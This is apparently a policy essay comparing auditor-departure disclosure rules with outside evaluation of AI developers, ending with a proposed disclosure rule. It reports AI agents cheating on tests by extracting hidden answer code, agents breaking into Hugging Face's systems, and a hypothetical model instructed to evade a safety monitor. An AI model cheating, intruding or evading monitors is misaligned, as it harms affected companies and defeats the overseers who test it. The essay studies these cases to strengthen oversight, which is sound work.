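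EY had raised concerns about 11 export transactions in 2024. The special committee reviewed them and saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. The committee relied partly on legal work done for the company's regular compliance process. If employees were deceiving the compliance team, as Liang believes, the review could have missed it.

The indictment is a reason to give the committee's findings on exports less weight than they seemed to deserve in December 2024. It does not show that EY was right. The charges are allegations, it is not clear that they concern any of the 11 transactions, and they do not bear on whether Super Micro recorded its revenue correctly.

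### Enforcing the duty to disclose

The SEC can also bring a case against a company that misdescribes its auditor's departure. Companies file Form 8-K under the same part of the Securities Exchange Act as their annual reports, so misdescribing a disagreement on the form can in principle lead to the same kind of proceeding as false or missing financial statements.

Such a proceeding can move quickly when the facts are simple, as Longtop's did. The SEC began it on November 10, 2011, Longtop did not respond, and a judge revoked the registration of its shares on December 14. According to the SEC's *Order Making Findings and Revoking Registration by Default* (2011), the company had broken the law by failing to file one annual report and by leaving investors without reliable audited accounts for three earlier years. The order did not concern how Longtop had described Deloitte's departure. Revocation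 did not repay the shareholders harmed by the fraud.

A case about a misdescribed disagreement would be harder to prove. The SEC would have to establish what each side said and when, and then show that the auditor would have mentioned the matter in its report. With Overstock, the SEC would have had to decide whether Grant Thornton changed its position. The firm's letter contradicted the company, but the company could point to the firm's own report of October 30. The former auditor is the obvious witness, but it may resist handing over its papers, as Deloitte did in the Longtop investigation.

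SEC staff can sometimes do as much by asking questions. Their letter of November 3, which arrived before Overstock dismissed Grant Thornton, forced the company to defend its accounting in writing. If Byrne was right about the timing, the letter also led Grant Thornton to take a firmer line.

### What the auditor settles in private

A departing auditor can influence a filing without contradicting it. According to Thomson Reuters, companies typically send the auditor a draft of their Form 8-K and seek its approval before filing, because they know the auditor's letter will become public. A company that has left out a disagreement may add it at this stage. A published contradiction like Grant Thornton's means the two sides did not agree on the wording beforehand, so counting only letters that contradict filings understates how much the requirement affects what companies write.

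The same private exchange can also produce a bland text that suits both sides. An auditor that leaves on good terms has less reason to speak plainly than Grant Thornton, Deloitte and EY did. Overstock's chief executive was publicly blaming Grant Thornton, while Deloitte and EY had given up the client's fees and needed to distance themselves from accounts they did not trust.

An auditor that stays with a client has even less reason to disclose a disagreement than one that resigns. In April 2009, two years before Deloitte resigned from Longtop, a Deloitte auditor wanted to ask Longtop's customers to confirm their contracts. Palaschuk objected that American standards did not require this. The auditor sent him several standards that recommended the procedure but did not require it, then agreed to use other tests. In November 2010, Deloitte suggested that Longtop hire an independent investigator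 to look into rumours about its revenue, and Longtop's managers said this was unnecessary.

Both exchanges concerned how far the auditors would check revenue that later turned out to be partly invented. Neither required a filing, because Deloitte was still the company's auditor. The emails and meeting minutes became public only because investors sued, and Scheindlin described them in her June 2014 opinion, three years after the company collapsed. No one knows how many similar exchanges occurred at companies that were never sued.

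## Disputes between AI developers and outside evaluators

Companies that build advanced AI also let outside evaluators test their models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) or review their safety practices. Like an auditor, an evaluator sees evidence that the public can't. But each developer negotiates its own terms with each evaluator, including what the evaluator may publish. In the autumn of 2026, some of their disputes over those terms became public.

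### Who evaluates AI developers, and who pays

Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or review the company's precautions. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on the same risk, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Government institutes also evaluate models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with one in the US and one in Britain.

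A US public company must have an auditor, who gives an opinion on its accounts as a whole, but no law requires an AI developer to invite an outside evaluator. A developer that chooses to can invite several and ask each a different question, and none of them has to give an overall verdict.

Evaluators also have no equivalent of GAAP. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time (METR, 2026). But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust.

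In Magee and Tseng's model, a client has power over its auditor only when competent audit firms disagree about the right accounting treatment. AI evaluators have more room to disagree than auditors do, because two evaluators could treat the same issue differently without either breaking an agreed rule.

Unlike financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, METR takes no fees from AI companies. It does use their products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An unpaid evaluator has no future profit to protect, unlike the auditor in DeAngelo's theory, but it still needs the developer to give it access again.

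Evaluators and company staff also know one another. METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to investors and staff of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where few people outside the companies have the necessary skills.

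### How much evaluators get to see

Most evaluators have tested models hurriedly, shortly before release. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed this. An auditor whose client severely limited its work would normally have to disclaim an opinion, which investors would recognise as a warning. Evaluators have no equivalent signal and can only describe the limits on their work, which readers may overlook.

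For its June test, METR had remote access to the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered some questions about risk. METR warned that this kind of testing cannot show whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, where they are supposed to be able to see its internal systems and talk to its staff. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. An evaluator who sees more also learns more trade secrets, which gives the developer a stronger reason to control what the evaluator publishes.

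### Who controls the published report

METR did its June test under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. There was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But METR pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

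OpenAI had tighter control over a pilot review that METR and Redwood carried out between July 21 and August 11. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected more openness in future.

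In September, Amodei and OpenAI both promised evaluators better terms. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of their "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

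The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can also be what shows how risky a model is.

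Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

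Neither company's reply directly contradicts the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's reply concerned the full text of a report, and OpenAI can substantially influence a report by redacting parts of it. The practice it described was also more generous than the terms of its summer pilot, although it may have changed those terms since.

Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator. Some developers' contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. How much they restrict an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes almost everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can in effect veto most of the report, even without a right to approve it.

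### The review of OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how such a review works.

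OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions for the review, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour. They also agreed that the reviewers would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI had investigated it. The reviewers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

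OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted gaps in the data. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It supplied a much fuller set only on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers said both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

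The reviewers estimated that even the final data covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board used to coordinate the attack. Some of the rest was missing for technical reasons, and they saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts. But they could not search OpenAI's records directly and had to ask for what they wanted. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse most of it. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time.

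OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these word for word, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The reviewers marked the redactions in the published report and stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

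The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues said that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their claims and conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions readily and supplying more data when asked.

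Auditors under pressure from a client rarely admit it publicly. The footnote makes the reviewers more credible, but it does not identify which passages would have been harsher. The concern behind it is also reasonable. A public company must have an auditor even if the last audit was harsh, but OpenAI did not have to let anyone in. If the first outside review of such an incident had humiliated the company, the next developer might have refused one.

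OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the reviewers' work, but the reviewers didn't see the report before publication. Under Item 304, by contrast, a company must send its former auditor a copy of its disclosure and ask whether the auditor agrees with it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

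Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that appears in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

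Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

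OpenAI said that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press (2026) reported. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It did not say publicly what the information was.

The two accounts partly overlap. Korbak's job required him to share information with METR, but OpenAI's policies limited what he could share, so he might have considered a message good work while OpenAI considered it a breach. Outsiders can't tell whether he breached the policies without seeing both the policies and the messages.

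The dispute matters to evaluators whichever side is right, because they learn much from employees. The reviewers of the July incident spoke to nine researchers in some depth. If employees don't know what they may say to an evaluator, they will probably say less. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", though nobody has measured this. The three also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for stepping away from outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

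### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty was to test Anthropic's models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

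Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluations directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace company funding. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Accounting firms faced much the same criticism in the 1980s, when they sold consulting to companies they audited. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, which gives it some protection against depending on one client.

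In October Anthropic began giving similar access to METR, which would fund its own work and publish its results. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a developer they evaluate. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, six METR staff were to receive nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team sees, except user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing, but it could ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand. Other evaluators would have different access and publication rights.

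If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator under the policy it described to Reuters, Faculty would need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR would not. Anthropic would then have more control over Faculty, the evaluator it pays, than over METR.

A developer can redact much of an evaluator's evidence while leaving its conclusions alone, as happened with a METR report from November. METR had examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a project that began before the embedded programme. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and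 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would help other companies speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, but a company could use it to withhold almost any detail about progress in AI.

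Buck, a Redwood researcher who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of reporting "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as criticism. The evaluator publishes a conclusion based on private evidence without revealing the evidence. Auditors do the same, but investors know which standards they applied. METR's readers have to trust its judgment, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

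### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They would mainly study whether OpenAI's models do what people intend (their "alignment") and whether its safeguards work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal systems, which could include source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The terms differ between evaluators.

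| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
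| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds |

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported several of these limits, and also that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the article drew on the published terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), the same newsletter writer welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and expected longer embedded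 projects to follow.

Under the terms Apollo published, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

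Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Item 304 similarly requires a company to disclose that its former auditor has refused to write a letter, though in Apollo's case it is OpenAI, the company being evaluated, that does the confirming. Readers would learn from a refusal that a claim is unconfirmed, but not whether it is true.

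### Why a dropped evaluator might say nothing

None of these reports, statements and news accounts describes a developer dropping an evaluator because of a finding. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it under current arrangements.

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it can switch off the company's monitoring. The developer argues that the test was unrealistic, then doesn't invite the evaluator to test its next model. To explain what happened, the evaluator would have to describe a finding about the unreleased model. Under terms like those METR accepted in June, the developer could legally stop the evaluator from doing so. The newer right to disclose redactions helps only if the evaluator publishes a report.

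The evaluator might still be free to say that the work had ended, but evaluations often last only days or weeks, so an ending would not look unusual. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations and marks each as a partnership with the developer or as work without its involvement. It lists OpenAI's models as partnerships, from o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. If a later model were missing, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had refused access, METR had declined the work, or there had been too little time. A developer can also keep the evaluator but give it less to examine. Under Item 304, a serious dispute about the scope of an audit counts as a disagreement, but nobody has to report a dispute about the scope of an AI evaluation.

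An evaluator that complains in public may also lose invitations from other developers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Buck wrote, however, that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. METR can also test public models without the developer's help, as it did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

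There may also be no case to find. Developers have used outside evaluators for only a few years, and they sometimes tolerate criticism. METR's staff helped write an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents in August, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. But METR is well known, and the three dismissed researchers had publicly warned OpenAI not to pull back from outside evaluators. OpenAI could probably have dropped a smaller evaluator without anyone noticing.

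## A disclosure rule for AI developers that drop an evaluator

In 2026, American lawmakers began writing rules for outside review of AI developers. They borrowed several ideas from financial auditing, such as yearly audits and a ban on tying an evaluator's pay to its findings. But their texts rarely include a duty to explain why an evaluator has left.

### What the laws and bills require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop "frontier" (the most advanced) AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside organisation every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls ensure compliance. The requirement applies to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois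 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's main law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act are otherwise similar but do not require independent audits.

The audit covers the part of the Illinois law that deals with frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A framework is a developer's own published plan for measuring and controlling catastrophic risks, so the evaluator mainly checks whether the developer has followed its plan rather than whether the plan is adequate.

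An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is more detailed. Neither the developer nor the evaluator may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit provisions do not cover what happens if the developer changes evaluators or disputes a finding. A critical report would still become public, at least in part. But the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, so a developer that dismissed its evaluator before the audit was finished would have nothing to publish.

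California's governor signed two further laws in September 2026. The first, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set standards for "independent verification organisations" and designate those that meet them. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. Neither the organisation nor the developer has to disclose that the developer has dropped it.

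The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from doing certain audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report auditor misconduct to the state. The official digest mentions no duty to report a dismissal or a disagreement. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

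The most detailed text is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the Illinois measure, it would require a yearly check on whether large developers follow their own frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a federally licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

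The licensed evaluator would report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, at least every six months. Each report would have to describe any important limits on the evaluator's access. If a report recommending changes arrived on June 1, the developer would have until June 15 to tell the evaluator what it will do about them. The evaluator would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer would have to send this opinion to the official by July 1.

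This is stronger than Item 304 in one respect, because the official would hear of a disagreement even if the evaluator stayed. But the bill doesn't require anyone to report a change of evaluator or the reasons for it. The official would see a new name in the next filing and have to ask why. If an evaluator were dismissed between reports, its findings since the last report might also go undisclosed. The evaluator would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of identifying it, but most disputes would be about something less urgent.

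If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose new duties on developers in this area. That could displace the Illinois audit and any state rule modelled on Item 304.

### Private commitments and proposals

Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026. Reuters reported that the accord contained no explanation of how the reviews should work. The same month, evaluators published an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, setting out minimum conditions that include independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation comes closest to the concern behind Item 304, because a developer can retaliate against a critical evaluator by quietly ending its invitations, which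 is hard to prove.

To counter opinion shopping, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement that "prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors". It also proposes that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers and observe a waiting period when they move between evaluating and working in the industry. A body like the PCAOB would oversee the evaluators.

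Standard terms could prevent some shopping for accommodating evaluators, because a developer gains less from it if every evaluator insists on the same access and the same right to publish. Item 304 applies later, after a company has changed its mind about its auditor. A standard contract could combine the two approaches by also requiring both sides to explain how the engagement ended. Evaluators could adopt such a clause without waiting for legislation, provided that enough of them refused to work without it.

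### What a listed AI company would have to disclose

AI developers may soon sell shares to the public, in what Reuters describes as potentially major listings. A listed developer would have to follow Item 304 like any other public company. If it replaced its financial auditor, it would have four business days to report the change and any disagreement over its accounts.

Item 304 would not require an AI developer to report that it had replaced the organisation that tests its models, because the rule covers only accountants. A safety dispute could fall under the rule only indirectly. Suppose customers are suing over damage caused by a model. If the accounting firm wants the notes to the accounts to mention the lawsuits and the company refuses, that is a disagreement under Item 304. An evaluator's warning that the same model is unsafe would not count as one, even if the accounting firm relied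 on that warning.

Other securities rules might require the developer to describe a safety problem that threatened its business. But the company would decide whether the problem was serious enough to matter to investors, and the evaluator would not submit a letter. A problem may also put the public at serious risk while having little effect on the company's value.

### An illustrative rule

The rule in this table is hypothetical. It adapts Item 304 to AI developers to show which parts transfer easily and which do not.

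| Part | Item 304 | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Public companies | AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Relationship covered | The independent accountant | Any outside organisation, paid or unpaid, that gets non-public access in order to assess catastrophic risks or the precautions against them |
| What ends it | Resignation, dismissal or declining re-election | The same, plus non-renewal or a major loss of access |
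| Disagreement | A difference that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction | The same test, applied to a finding, a test method, the scope of the work or access |
| Undisputed warnings | Four reportable events | Four similar warnings |
| The replacement | Certain advice it gave before being hired | Its earlier views on the disputed question, and how many other evaluators the developer asked |
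| Who is told, and when | The SEC and the public, within four business days | A regulator in full and the public in brief, within four business days |
| Reply | The former auditor's letter, filed by the company | The former evaluator's letter, sent directly to the regulator within ten business days, with a public version |
| Later use | The effect on profit of rejecting the old auditor's method | The old evaluator's judgment, if the next model has the same disputed safeguard |

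The rule defines a relationship by access because a developer can take access away. An academic can test a public chatbot and publish the results without anyone's permission. Payment is not part of the definition because an unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill as much as a paid one.

Deciding when a relationship has ended is the hardest part, because an evaluation may last a week and then stop. Under the illustrative rule, an evaluation counts as ended without renewal if the developer asks someone else the same question about its next major model, if it releases that model without asking anyone, or if 12 months pass with no new work. Most of these endings would be routine, and the developer would say so in its disclosure.

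A loss of access is serious if it prevents the evaluator from repeating an important earlier test. For example, a developer might stop providing the version of a model without safeguards, which an evaluator needs to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. OpenAI said in September that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts, according to Reuters. A written agreement would provide the record of the original access that is needed to show that access has shrunk.

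As in Item 304, only people at decision-making level can have a disagreement. For the evaluator, this means the person who signs its conclusions. For the developer, it means the people who decide whether to release or use the model. Disagreements count even if the two sides settled them, except for first impressions that new facts corrected. The four warnings are:

1. The evaluator told the developer that a safeguard was too weak for the risk it was meant to control.
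2. The evaluator said that it could no longer rely on what the developer told it, or did not want its name attached to the developer's account of its work.
3. The evaluator said that it needed more time or access to follow up a serious concern, and did not get it before the work ended.
4. The evaluator found something that undermined a safety claim the developer had already published, and the developer had not corrected the claim.

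A former auditor may refuse to write the letter, which leaves investors unsure whether it agrees with the company. The last major change in the illustrative rule is that the evaluator must at least state whether it agrees with the developer's account, even if it has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the developer files nothing, the evaluator must tell the regulator, as an auditor must in Canada.

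Evaluators would need legal protection for letters written in good faith. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators against most claims for losses from an AI catastrophe. That protection probably wouldn't help if a developer sued over a damaging letter, because that would be a different kind of claim.

### An invented case

A developer called Calder has a monitor meant to detect a model's attempts to get around the company's controls. Calder promises in its published framework that the monitor will catch at least 95% of such attempts. In February 2027, an evaluator called Wren tests the monitor on Calder 4, an unreleased model. Wren instructs the model to hide what it is doing. The monitor catches 130 of 200 attempts, or 65%.

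Wren reports on March 1 that the monitor is inadequate. Calder's chief scientist rejects the finding on March 12, arguing that nobody would give the model such an instruction in practice. In Calder's own tests, which do not include the instruction, the monitor caught 388 of 400 attempts, or 97%. Wren offers to repeat its tests without the instruction if Calder gives it another week, but Calder refuses and releases the model on March 22.

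In April, Calder asks two other evaluators how they would test the monitor. One of them, Pike, says it would not tell the model to hide its actions. On Tuesday, May 4, Calder hires Pike to test Calder 5. Under the rule, Wren's engagement has now ended, and Calder must report this by Monday, May 10.

| Subject | Public notice | Full report to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Calder has given Wren's work on monitoring to another evaluator. | The same, with the contracts |
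| Disagreement | Wren found that the monitor fell short of Calder's published standard. Calder disputed the test method. | Both sets of results, the test instructions and the letters between the two sides |
| Warnings | None apart from the disagreement | None apart from the disagreement |
| Replacement | Calder asked two evaluators how they would test the monitor and hired Pike, which shared its view of the disputed method. | The names and answers of both evaluators |

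Wren has until May 24 to reply. It agrees with most of the notice but objects to the third row, which omits that Wren asked for another week and Calder refused. That request is the third kind of warning. The developer's omission and the evaluator's correction both become public.

Pike tests the same monitor on Calder 5 and finds that it catches 96% of attempts. Calder can report this result when it releases the model on June 14, but it must add that Wren judged the same monitor inadequate. If Calder had replaced the monitor in the meantime, it would not have to disclose Wren's judgment, so the rule gives Calder a reason to fix the disputed safeguard.

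Without the rule, the public might have seen only Pike's 96%. With it, the regulator would know exactly what Wren and Calder disagreed about, though not who was right. Wren could argue that a safeguard should work against a model that is trying hard to defeat it, and Calder's objection is reasonable if the monitor has a narrower purpose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could order a further assessment to reproduce or check Wren's findings. That would do part of what Rietberg wanted from his inquiry centres, though the result would not necessarily bind anyone.

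### No agreed standards

When a company disagrees with its auditor, both sides can cite GAAP. AI evaluators have no equivalent, so critics could say that a disagreement about safety is only a difference of opinion. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405, calling the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. She warned that a register of auditors without clear standards would create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill, testifying that businesses would not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

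A disclosure rule depends less on shared standards than a register does, because it does not certify that anyone is competent or correct. The developer's own framework also provides a rough standard. Wren did not need an industry standard to show that 65% was below the 95% Calder had promised. Weak standards also make it easier to shop for a favorable evaluator, which strengthens the case for requiring disclosure.

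The objection still applies when a framework is vague. If Calder had promised only "robust monitoring", Wren would have had nothing to measure the result against, and readers would have learned only that the two organisations disagreed about what the phrase meant. A disclosure rule might also encourage developers to make vaguer promises. Regulators could limit this by requiring frameworks to state measurable thresholds. Illinois partly does this by asking developers how they define theirs.

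### Several evaluators at once

A company has one main auditor, but an AI developer may use six evaluators and change two of them every year, so dropping one may be routine. If ten developers each changed two, they would file 20 notices a year, and perhaps only two or three would follow a dispute. Item 4.01 filings have a similar problem, since most of them report a routine change.

AI developers would file so few notices that journalists and regulators could read every one, which nobody can do with the thousands of auditor changes. But with so few cases, researchers could never measure the rule's effects statistically.

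A developer that uses several evaluators can also shop for favourable opinions without dropping anyone. It can keep all six and quote only the most favourable, or give each such a narrow question that none sees how the risks fit together. Brundage and colleagues warn against the related mistake of judging a whole company from a test of one part. They recommend examining the organisation as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A rule about departures cannot ensure that kind of examination. Requiring developers to list, with each new model, every evaluator that worked on it and the question each one studied would at least help.

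### Developers that stop inviting evaluators

Most evaluators work for a developer because it has chosen to let them in. If an unhappy ending becomes public, the developer may decide not to begin. A developer that cares only about its own interests will invite an evaluator if

*B* > *C* + *rD*

Here *B* is the benefit of the evaluation, including better safety and public trust. *C* is the ordinary downside, such as staff time and the risk of a leak. *D* is the harm from disclosing a dispute, and *r* is the chance of having one. Suppose *B* = 5, *C* = 3 and *D* = 20. A careful developer with a 5% chance of a dispute expects a total downside of 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4, which is less than the benefit, so it invites the evaluator. A careless developer with a 15% chance expects 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 6, so it does not. The rule would then discourage the developers that most need evaluators from inviting them.

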